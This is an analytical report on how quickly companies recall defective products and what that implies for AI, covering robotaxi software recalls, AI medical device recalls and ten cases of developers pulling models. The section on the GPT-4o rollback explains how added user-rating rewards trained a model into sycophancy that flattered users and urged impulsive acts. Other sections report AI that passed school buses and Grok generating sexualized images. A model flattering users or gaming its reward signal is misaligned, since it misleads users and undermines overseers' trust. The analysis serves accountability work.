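Meike Eilert, Satish Jayachandran and two colleagues studied 381 NHTSA investigations from 1999 to 2012 and found that carmakers took longer to issue a recall after an investigation opened when the problem was more severe. This surprised the researchers, according to *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017). Jayachandran speculated about two reasons. People inside the company may communicate badly about a serious problem because nobody wants to take responsibility for it. A serious problem may also take more work to trace, and the company has to be sure that the repair removes it. Only the first reason would make the delay a failing on the company's part.

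Another possible explanation is NHTSA's procedure for handling complaints. The agency rates each complaint from 1 to 5, based on how much harm the defect could do and whether a driver could detect it (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024, *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*). A rating of 5 is cause to open a preliminary evaluation, while the agency collects milder complaints until it has more information. If NHTSA sorted complaints similarly during the period Eilert studied, severe cases entered her data earlier, when less was known about them. They would then take longer to reach a recall even if carmakers worked on every defect at the same speed. The most demanding cases also go on to a second stage, an engineering analysis. These analyses stayed open for an average of 539 days between 2009 and 2021, compared with 203 for preliminary evaluations.

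Brands with better reputations recalled faster and did more to compensate their customers. Companies also lost more stock market value the longer they took. A carmaker that delays a recall to protect early sales, as *Before It's Too Late* predicts, may therefore see a larger fall in its share price later.

Other research makes it doubtful that faster recalls generally benefit companies. *Managing product recalls*, a thesis on toy recalls, found that faster recalls improve customers' goodwill but reduce shareholders' wealth. *Is Time of the Essence*, a 2026 study of 1,221 car recalls by Narayanan, Shah and Venkataraman, starts from research suggesting that fast recalls may not serve a company or its shareholders. Estimates of a recall's effect on share prices range from a gain of about 6% to a loss of more than 17%, according to *Product Recall*, a 2024 review by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis.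 The review counts Eilert's study among those that found no significant average reaction. Eilert's result is therefore about late recalls compared with early ones, and it leaves open whether investors dislike recalls as such.

### Toys, and the trouble with different clocks

The toy studies measure time to recall from the day a toy first went on sale. Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011) examined 528 US toy recalls and divided them into preventive recalls, made before any reported injury or damage, and reactive ones. Preventive recalls took about 750 days, roughly 150 days longer than reactive recalls, according to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*. The researchers suspected that companies were delaying to protect their market value, since investors often see a preventive recall as an admission of guilt.

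The time from first sale to recall is weak support for that conclusion, because it includes the months before anyone noticed the defect. People quickly notice a defect in a toy that hurts children soon after launch, while an inspector may take two years to find a weak seam. Preventive recalls would then look slow even if the company acted within a day of finding the defect.

The same objection applies to *Hazard severity and time to recall* (Muralidharan, Hora and Bapuji, 2022), a larger study of 833 toy recalls by 445 companies from 1988 to 2018. When the hazard was severe, recalls took longer if the company had issued recalls before, if the fault lay in the design, or if the toy was expensive. Muralidharan gives a partial explanation for the design result in *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*. Toy companies usually design their own products but contract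 out the manufacturing, so they can blame manufacturing faults on overseas factories. He also gives the contrary example of Johnson & Johnson, which recalled millions of Tylenol bottles within a week in 1982 after tampering had killed several people, but took two years to recall products that smelled bad.

Past recalls made toy companies slower to recall products with severe hazards, but seem to make carmakers faster. Muralidharan, quoted by MacEwan University (2021), calls the contrast surprising and suggests that toy companies remember what their last serious recall cost them. *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry* (Ni and Huang, 2018) found that carmakers with more past recalls took less time to go from the first report of a suspected defect to a recall.

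The two results may not conflict. The toy sample contains fewer than two recalls per company, so "experience" often means a single earlier recall. The six carmakers in Ni and Huang's study were the largest in the American market and had departments that handled recalls all the time. The studies also measure different delays. An experienced carmaker may handle a known defect faster, which would shorten the delay measured in the car study, while the toy study mostly measures how long defects went unnoticed.

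Food recalls have a clearer starting point for measuring response time, because a manufacturer could have learned of the danger on the day its supplier announced a recall. Lawson, Potter and colleagues counted from that day for 407 pairs of suppliers and food manufacturers from 2004 to 2013, according to Food Safety News' *Study finds FDA data shows recall response time is affected by distance*. Experienced manufacturers responded faster, which supports the car result. Manufacturers responded more slowly when the same supplier's recall affected more companies. If they simply wanted to avoid attention by recalling alongside others, they might have responded faster in those cases, though competition for trucks and storage could also have delayed them.

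| Study | Sample | The clock starts when | Recalls take longer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilert and colleagues, reported by Vath | 381 car investigations, 1999–2012 | NHTSA opens an investigation | The problem is severe, or the brand has a weaker reputation |
| Ni and Huang | Recalls by six carmakers, 2000–2012 | Someone first reports a suspected defect | The report comes from outside, a supplier is at fault, the design is flawed, or more models are involved |
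| Hora and colleagues, reported by strategy+business | 528 toy recalls, 1993–2008 | The toy first goes on sale | The recall precedes any injury, or the design is flawed |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 833 toy recalls, 1988–2018 | The toy first goes on sale | For severe hazards: the company has recalled before, the design is flawed, or the toy is expensive |
| Lawson and colleagues, reported by Food Safety News | 407 supplier–manufacturer pairs, 2004–2013 | The supplier announces its recall | The supplier is far away, or more companies are affected |

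Average delays vary just as much. *Journalists and social media users are key drivers behind product recall decisions* (Astvansh, 2024) reports that vehicle manufacturers take an average of 465 days to issue a recall after becoming aware of a defect, while health care manufacturers take 136. The average for cars in Damavandi and Astvansh's data on NHTSA investigations is 579 days. Companies supply the awareness dates themselves, and a company that was slow to act has a reason to report a later date.

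### The people who decide

Researchers can vary one fact at a time in an experiment, but not in recall records. For *The decision to recall* (2018), Ball, Shah and Donohue asked 167 managers at a large medical device company to make recall decisions, then repeated the test with 614 people recruited online. The managers were less likely to recall a device if a physician could spot the defect before using it, and more likely to recall it if they understood the root cause. In a further experiment with 372 online participants, the researchers traced the effect of detectability mainly to how much harm people expected, and less to what they thought the recall would cost.

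The result on root causes helps explain why design flaws appear among the slow recalls in both cars and toys. People hesitate to act on a fault they cannot explain, and a design flaw is often harder to trace than a bad batch of paint. The result on detectability is about managers who rely on users to catch a defect before it hurts anyone, as when a surgeon notices it on the tray. It does not show that managers ignore faults that have become public. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the only professionals in the sample worked for one company.

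Research on executives' pay looks at how many recalls a company has rather than how fast it acts. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, argue that stock options make chief executives less cautious, because the holder gains when the share price rises and loses little when it falls. They found that FDA-regulated companies that gave their chief executives a larger share of pay in options later had more recalls. The link was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or had long been in the job.

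Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball and colleagues studied 4,271 recalls by 92 listed makers of medical products between 2002 and 2013. They compared each company with itself as the share of women on its board changed, which removes any fixed difference between companies. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* reports that a rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with companies recalling the most dangerous products 16 days sooner after learning of the defect. It was also associated with 30% more recalls for minor defects. The effect on the most dangerous products appeared only when a board had at least two women. Companies with women on their boards made the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards, a 35% reduction in the delay, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker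 to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*.

Comparing a company with itself over time is a good method, but boards do not change at random. A company that appoints more women may also be tightening its quality control or replacing its management, and either could speed up its recalls.

The pay and board studies also interpret a higher number of recalls in opposite ways. The pay study takes it to mean that the company sold more unsafe products, while the board study takes more recalls for minor defects to mean that the company was more careful. Either can be right, because a recall requires both a defect and a decision to admit it, and counts alone don't show whether a company had more defects or was more willing to admit them.

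That problem runs through Kini and colleagues' study of company finances as well. Their 816 recalls, from 2006 to 2010, cover cars, food, drugs, devices and consumer goods. They treat a recall as a sign of failed quality, and ask which companies have them:

- Companies with more debt had more recalls, perhaps because they cut costs to stay solvent.
- So did companies with a larger share of their market, a wider gap in pay between the chief executive and the next tier of managers, or a more unionised industry.
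- Companies that spent more on research, were more productive, had fewer suppliers or had committed long-term investors had fewer.

Options make a chief executive's pay sensitive to swings in the share price, but this sensitivity generally had no significant effect. This seems inconsistent with the result on options, though the samples and measures differ. A heavily indebted company could have a reason to postpone a recall it cannot afford, and its recall record would then make its products look better than they are. The study can't detect such delays because it explains whether companies recall products, not when.

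The study found that recalling companies lost an average of 1.72% of their market value, or about $286 million, over the eleven days around the announcement, while their main suppliers lost 1.23%. The recalling companies' sales then fell relative to those of similar companies, and their advertising rose. The sample includes only recalls that the press reported on a clear date, so it probably overrepresents the most damaging ones.

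### The people who watch

Regulators receive far fewer complaints than manufacturers do. Damavandi and Astvansh found that when NHTSA opened an investigation between 2009 and 2021, it had received an average of 44 complaints, while the manufacturer had received 222. The first related complaint had reached NHTSA 1,735 days (nearly five years) earlier. Drivers tend to complain to the dealer, and few know that NHTSA takes reports. A government audit in 2023 found that NHTSA routinely missed its own deadlines for finishing investigations, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023).

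Researchers disagree about how much carmakers fear such a regulator. Singh (2021), in *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, modelled the decisions of carmakers and NHTSA together, with each side guessing what the other would do, and found that carmakers recall proactively because they anticipate the agency's actions. Çolak and Bray, whose work Cho and colleagues cite, concluded that carmakers recall to avoid consumer complaints rather than government orders. The two motives are hard to separate because NHTSA investigations usually start with complaints.

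Singh also found that carmakers that spent more on lobbying made fewer voluntary recalls, with one fewer for every $417,014 spent. Political influence is a more likely explanation than better cars, because he found evidence that the agency tended to favor companies that lobbied.

Astvansh found that criticism of a company's safety in the news was associated with fewer recalled units, and praise with more. Managers who have had good coverage may be more willing to risk some bad news. Criticism on X, formerly Twitter, was associated with more recalled units, while praise there made little difference. The associations for both news and X were stronger when the defect was severe. These are correlations with the size of recalls, and they do not show that coverage made any recall happen sooner. They do suggest that predictions about recalls should separate complaints from users and criticism from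 journalists, because the two may have opposite effects.

### Defects that never become recalls

Almost all of these studies start from a list of recalls. Such lists omit defects that a company fixed quietly, hid successfully or never found, as well as those that the regulator investigated and dropped. Damavandi and Astvansh collected all 577 NHTSA investigations that closed between January 2009 and May 2021, and 268 of them had not led to a recall. Earlier research on investigations had looked almost exclusively at those that led to recalls.

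Some of those 268 cars were surely sound, but leaving out the defective ones can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose that carmakers investigate ten severe and ten mild defects, and that in each group half take 6 months to understand and half take 24. The companies recall every severe defect, but give up on a mild one if they don't understand it within a year. The severe recalls then take 15 months on average and the mild ones 6. Anyone who studied only the recalls would conclude that severity slows companies down, although they worked equally fast on both.

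This could account for part of Eilert's result. The standard statistical remedy is to keep the unrecalled cases in the data and record how long each had gone without a recall when observation ended. The NHTSA files now make that possible for cars, though they still contain only the suspected defects that reached the agency and led it to act.

Recall studies can miss defects that go unrecalled for years, such as the General Motors ignition switch, which was recalled in 2014. Cho and colleagues recount that NHTSA considered a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, and decided against it both times. By August 2015, 124 deaths had been linked to the defect. Several of the main studies use data that end in 2012 or 2013, so they don't include this recall. The longest delays are the most likely to fall outside the data, so the published average delays are probably too short.

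The evidence on what recalls cost companies has a similar gap. Researchers know how a company's share price moved after a recall, but not how it would have moved if the company had kept quiet. They also rarely see the companies that kept quiet and were never found out. Singh notes that most studies treat a recall as an external shock, although the company usually chose to make it.

### Regularities that may hold in other industries

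No one has combined these results in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, according to Astvansh, Antia and Tellis. The best available substitute is agreement across products and methods, and by that standard the most reliable finding is that companies act more slowly when a problem is hard to diagnose. Design flaws are associated with slower recalls of cars and toys, and in the device experiment, understanding the cause made managers more willing to act. This effect should be strongest for AI developers when they want to patch a model, because a patch requires some idea of what went wrong, while restoring an earlier version does not.

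We can also safely expect that danger alone will not make a company recall a product quickly. The stronger claim, that greater severity causes delay, rests on one main car study, whose result could plausibly have a statistical explanation, and on toy studies in which the effect depends on the company and the defect. Experience with recalls probably helps companies that have enough of them to build a routine, as carmakers do, but a company with only one earlier recall may have learned just that recalls are expensive.

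The gap between what makers and regulators know should be at least as wide for hosted models, because no agency regularly receives complaints about them. The length of recall delays will not predict how long developers take to withdraw a model, because a carmaker's 465 days include finding a repair for parts already on the road, while a developer can take a hosted model offline the same day.

The finding that recalls cluster in time should be applied to AI most cautiously. It comes from one dataset, has several explanations besides firms following one another, and took thousands of dated recalls to detect. If a handful of AI developers with a few public withdrawals each followed one another closely, no one could distinguish the pattern from coincidence.

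## Recall records of AI in cars and medical devices

Driving software and AI-enabled medical devices fall under recall law, so their manufacturers must report the dates and causes of recalls to regulators, while developers of hosted models can keep such information private. Many of these manufacturers can also fix a defect with a software update, so their records show how quickly and openly companies act when the repair itself costs little.

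### Tesla and Cruise

Tesla could already update its cars over the internet in 2021, when NHTSA asked why it had changed Autopilot without filing a recall notice. Most of the delay still came before the recall, because NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot took 28 months to produce one. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the cars an update with extra warnings and checks. Tesla said in its recall filing that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

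In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works, after 20 crashes in cars that had already received the update. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily undo it.

Two earlier recalls concerned Tesla's more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software. The first, in January 2022, covered 53,822 cars with a function that let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla had built the function on purpose and switched it off with an update. The second, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars that could break traffic rules at intersections. Tesla filed it three weeks after NHTSA requested a recall.

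Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, halted its driverless service before it recalled its cars. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise halted driverless service nationwide two days later. On November 7, it filed a recall of 950 vehicles, with an update meant to keep a car still after a crash like this one.

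The cars were already off the road by then, but the recall put the fault on the public record. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is more like the developer of a hosted model than any carmaker is. It owns all its vehicles, knows which software each one runs, and can update them without asking customers for permission.

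Waymo gave an unusually full chronology of its school bus recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo dates the first known case to September 22. Its engineers identified the behavior in October, and on October 30 a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. All 3,067 vehicles had the fix by November 17. Waymo's Safety Board, a separate body, did not decide on a recall until December 2.

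The chronology in Waymo's filing doesn't mention that NHTSA had asked about a recall. NHTSA had opened an investigation on October 17, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before the one that prompted the investigation. On November 24 Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file a recall for its fix. Waymo's board made its decision eight days later, though the timing doesn't prove that her email caused the recall.

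Waymo also kept the service running while it worked on the problem. Austin's school district, which had counted 19 incidents, asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo could also have rolled back the software, since by its account the behavior appeared only with the August release. It wrote new software instead and gave no reason. A rollback would also have removed any other improvements in the August release, which in a car may include safety fixes.

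The fix did not end the incidents. The NTSB is investigating two from January 2026, both in Austin. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

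NHTSA's finding shows that the fix was incomplete, but not that it was useless. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before every car had the fix, but the period afterwards was much longer, and the fleet was growing. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before and 15 in the ten months after, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, which neither it nor Waymo has published.

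### Waymo on flooded roads and freeways

Waymo acted much faster when it could withdraw part of its service. On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, while engineers were still developing a permanent fix.

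Waymo had more difficulty with freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognize the zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway trips on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

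The problem recurred about three months later. Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Effective November 11, California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into work zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. The ban was Waymo's second halt on California freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

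On November 19, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes before it had finished a remedy. The same day, it filed another over intersections where police direct traffic, after a crash in which something briefly blocked a robotaxi's view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for the second recall on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The construction-zone recall in June was Waymo's sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, so these are its seventh and eighth.

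Waymo describes the newer fault as entering a closed lane and continuing to drive in it. This may have a different technical cause from the fault in the earlier freeway recall, but the danger to road workers is the same.

### Quick repairs and slower filings

| Recall | Earliest date on record | Filing | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, rolling stops | January 2022, meetings with NHTSA | January 2022 | 53,822 | Update switched the function off |
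| Tesla, Full Self-Driving | January 25, 2023, NHTSA's request | February 15, 2023 | 362,758 | Update |
| Tesla, Autopilot | August 13, 2021, investigation opened | December 12, 2023 | 2,031,220 | Update |
| Cruise, dragging after a crash | October 2, 2023, crash | November 7, 2023 | 950 | Service halted, then update |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Before November 7, 2024 | May 12, 2025 | 1,212 | Update from November 7, 2024 |
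| Waymo, school buses | September 22, 2025, first known event | December 2025 | 3,067 | Update, November 5–17, 2025 |
| Waymo, flooded roads | April 20, 2026, event | May 1, 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on driving the same day |
| Waymo, construction zones | April 11, 2026, first event | June 12, 2026 | 3,871 | Limits on driving, then update, June 16–29 |
| Waymo, police directing traffic | Before November 6, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Update, complete on November 6 |
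| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | October 1, 2026, start of the incidents | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway service halted, fix pending |

Most of these recalls were quick by car industry standards. Carmakers take an average of 465 days from learning of a defect to issuing a recall. Waymo decided to recall 71 days after the first school-bus event and 58 days after the first construction-zone event. The comparison slightly favors Waymo, because it monitors its own cars through their sensors and can learn of an event the same day, whereas an ordinary carmaker has to wait for complaints to accumulate and for someone to connect them.

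Repairs were fast because they were cheap, but the paperwork could still take months. On November 7, 2024, Waymo began replacing the software later recalled over gates and chains, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo filed the recall six months later. A company that has already repaired every car gains nothing practical from filing, so the delay fits the economic models' prediction that companies will patch software quietly, although Waymo did eventually file.

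The legal deadline does little about this, because Waymo appears to count it from the day its Safety Board decides. The board decided on the flood recall on April 24, 2026, and NHTSA (2026) lists the company's report as arriving on May 1, exactly five working days later. The board first discussed the construction-zone defect on June 1 and asked for more information. It decided on that recall on June 8, and the company reported it on June 12, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment letter (2026). In the school-bus case, 33 days passed between the decision to send out an urgent fix and the decision to recall. A company may need that time to work out how dangerous a fault is, but it also controls when its board meets.

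A recall filing is useful even when it is late. The school-bus filing identifies the faulty releases, explains why the cars drove on, and lists 12 traffic citations. It also records the date the last car received the fix, so NHTSA could later separate incidents before that date from those after it. Without the filing, an outsider who saw a robotaxi pass a school bus in January 2026 could not have told whether the fault was new or one that Waymo believed it had fixed.

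The completion rate, which regulators use to judge recalls of ordinary cars, is a poor guide to whether a software update fixed the problem. Waymo reached 100% within two weeks of starting the school-bus recall and also updated every driverless car in the construction-zone recall, but similar incidents followed both. Replacing a cracked part removes the crack, whereas a change to driving software covers the situations its engineers thought of and tested. The Tesla query and Waymo's two repeats can't be used to estimate how often updates fall short, because they are only three cases and regulators look hardest at remedies that seem to have failed. But they are reason enough for regulators to count incidents after an update rather than treat its installation as the end of the recall.

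The restrictions mattered partly because defects recurred. Waymo could stop driving on freeways within a day of the May incidents, without knowing the cause, and return once it had a fix. A state permit reinforced that choice in California, where both Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026 were under a DMV order before they filed a federal recall.

### Medical devices

The main study of AI medical device recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues. Of the 950 devices that the FDA had authorized through November 2024, they found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total, an average of three per recalled device, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, followed by the loss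 or delay of a function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

One fault can affect several devices or produce several recall numbers, so there may be fewer than 182 separate faults behind the 182 events. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. It probably overstates how early recalls come, because the FDA had authorized many of the devices recently and any later recalls had not happened yet. The researchers also plotted a survival curve, which avoids this problem. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

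Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and Dai told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That route does not require a prospective trial in people, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A faulty device could therefore reach hospitals before anyone has tried it on a wide range of patients, and the hospitals would then find the errors within months.

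The link could have other causes. Listed companies accounted for 92% of the recalls, according to TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls*. They may skip validation because investors want early sales. But they may also handle complaints better, or sell more devices, which gives more doctors the chance to notice a fault. A small company's unvalidated device could be just as unreliable but never be recalled because hardly anyone uses it.

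A later study had a similar result. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 authorized devices and found that those with no information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Both studies cover FDA-authorized devices, probably many of the same ones, so the second is only partly independent of the first. Ren and Caiani also estimated that incorrect use of a device was associated with a recall rate 3.3 times as high. The plausible range ran from just under 1 to almost 11, where 1 would mean no effect.

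If the link between validation and recalls is causal, testing before release would prevent some recalls. The car records suggest that such testing is useful even where software is easy to update, because the first update may not fix the problem.

### Where a general-purpose model differs

A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The FDA authorizes a device for a stated purpose, such as finding strokes on a brain scan, and researchers can check its answers against what the patient turned out to have. A robotaxi does many tasks, but they are all part of driving. People use the same chatbot to write code, discuss an illness and plan a holiday, and a change that makes it safer for one purpose can make it worse for another. There is no obvious equivalent of a clinical trial for such a product, although a developer could run one for a particular use.

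There is also no agreed definition of a safety defect in a chatbot. Waymo could refer to traffic law, which requires its cars to remain stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out, and its board could compare the cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Even so, Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about Autopilot for more than two years. It is much harder to say how often a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice before it counts as defective, or whether to compare it with a doctor, a search engine or no advice at all. Some behavior, such as flattering a user, breaks no law. Developers can set their own thresholds, but then the company that pays for a recall also decides what requires one.

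A developer that patches a general-purpose model also has no duty to file a notice like the one NHTSA requires, though it could easily produce one. Waymo defined its school-bus recall by two software release dates, and the developer of a hosted model keeps similar records of which version ran when. The notice could give the first known incident, the cause, the date of the fix and any failures since. Without it, users who see a dangerous behavior return have no way to know that the company already tried to fix it.

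## Cases in which developers pulled or reversed their own models

Information about developers reversing their own general-purpose models comes from the developers' posts and press reports. Ten cases since late 2022 have dates reliable enough to compare. The developer made the decision in all ten, although regulators were pressing Elon Musk's company xAI over image editing in its chatbot Grok, and a US senator had complained to Google about its model Gemma.

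| Case | Release | First public complaint | Action | Kind of action | Stated reason | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica (Meta) | November 15, 2022 | Within days | After three days | Withdrawal of the public demo | Feedback from users | No |
| Midjourney's free trials | March 2023, with version 5 | March 2023 | Late March 2023 | Withdrawal of free access | Heavy demand and misuse | Paid service never stopped |
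| Gemini's images of people (Google) | February 1, 2024 | About February 20 | February 22, 2024 | Withdrawal of a feature | Historically inaccurate pictures | Yes, from August 2024 |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | April 24–25, 2025 | By April 27 | April 27–29, 2025 | Patch, then rollback | Overly flattering answers | Earlier version returned |
| Grok's replies on X (xAI) | July 7, 2025 | July 8 | July 8, 2025 | Withdrawal, then patch | Faulty instructions | Yes, within days |
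| Gemma in AI Studio (Google) | Months earlier | October 2025 | About November 1, 2025 | Withdrawal from one website | Wrong audience | API access never stopped |
| Grok's image editing on X (xAI) | Late December 2025 | Around New Year | January 9 and 14, 2026 | Limits on access, then patch | Sexualized images of real people | Stayed, with limits |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Within days | By June 11, 2026 | Patch | "Wrong tradeoff" | Limits stayed, now visible |
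| Instagram likenesses (Meta) | July 7, 2026 | By July 8 | July 10, 2026 | Withdrawal of a feature | "Missed the mark" | Meta gave no date |
| Google Earth's image tool | July 30, 2026 | By July 31 | July 31, 2026 | Withdrawal of a feature | Misuse | Google promised safeguards first |

Most of these developers acted within about a week of the first public complaint, whereas carmakers take more than a year on average to act after learning of a defect. But none of the developers withdrew a main commercial model. Galactica was a free demonstration, and researchers could still download the model behind it. After the senator said Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against her, Google removed it from a website where anyone could try it but kept it available to developers.

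Google Earth's AI image tool is one of two typical cases from July 2026. Users could zoom in on a place, type a description and get a realistic but false satellite image. Google removed the tool a day after launch. By then, users had made misleading and harmful images, according to *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (OECD, 2026). *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports Google's statement that professionals had found the tool useful, but that the company had also seen other uses.

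Meta's feature let people generate pictures of any adult with a public Instagram account by tagging that account. Meta had opted users in automatically, and opting out did not remove pictures that others had already made, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that privacy advocates and celebrities' representatives objected.

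Accounts differ on how long Meta's AI image feature lasted and whether the company withdrew it or paused it. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, wrote that it lasted a week, but the dates in Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* indicate three days. Meta said the feature was "no longer available", but Lacsina, in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, wrote that the company had told TechCrunch it was only pausing the rollout.

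### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the one clear rollback among the ten, and OpenAI explained it in unusual detail. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

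The fault came from training. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

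The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of the model's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough for training to start pushing a model toward flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user ratings carry 20% of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.88 to 0.82. If they carry 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.83 to 0.82.

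OpenAI's tests before launch missed the sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update, but this was weak reassurance because A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings among their measures, and the same kind of rating had helped cause the problem.

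Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over their impressions and launched the model. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote in the longer account. In the shorter one, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and had not mentioned the testers.

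The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the earlier version. That took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults on a service that 500 million people used each week. The time to recall was three days from the end of the rollout and longer from the testers' first doubts, though OpenAI has not disclosed how much longer.

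OpenAI promised several changes to its testing:

- It would let problems of behavior, including deception and personality, block a launch, even when the evidence was only a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

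The last promise answered another failure. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice.

The rollback removed one update but left in service GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in May 2024. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company. He had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI contests the family's claims. Seven more suits over harm to users followed in November. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until a planned retirement in February 2026, more than five months after the first suit.

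Raine died two weeks before the April update, so that update cannot have caused the harm his parents allege. OpenAI reversed the update by returning users to an earlier version, which the company regarded as sound.

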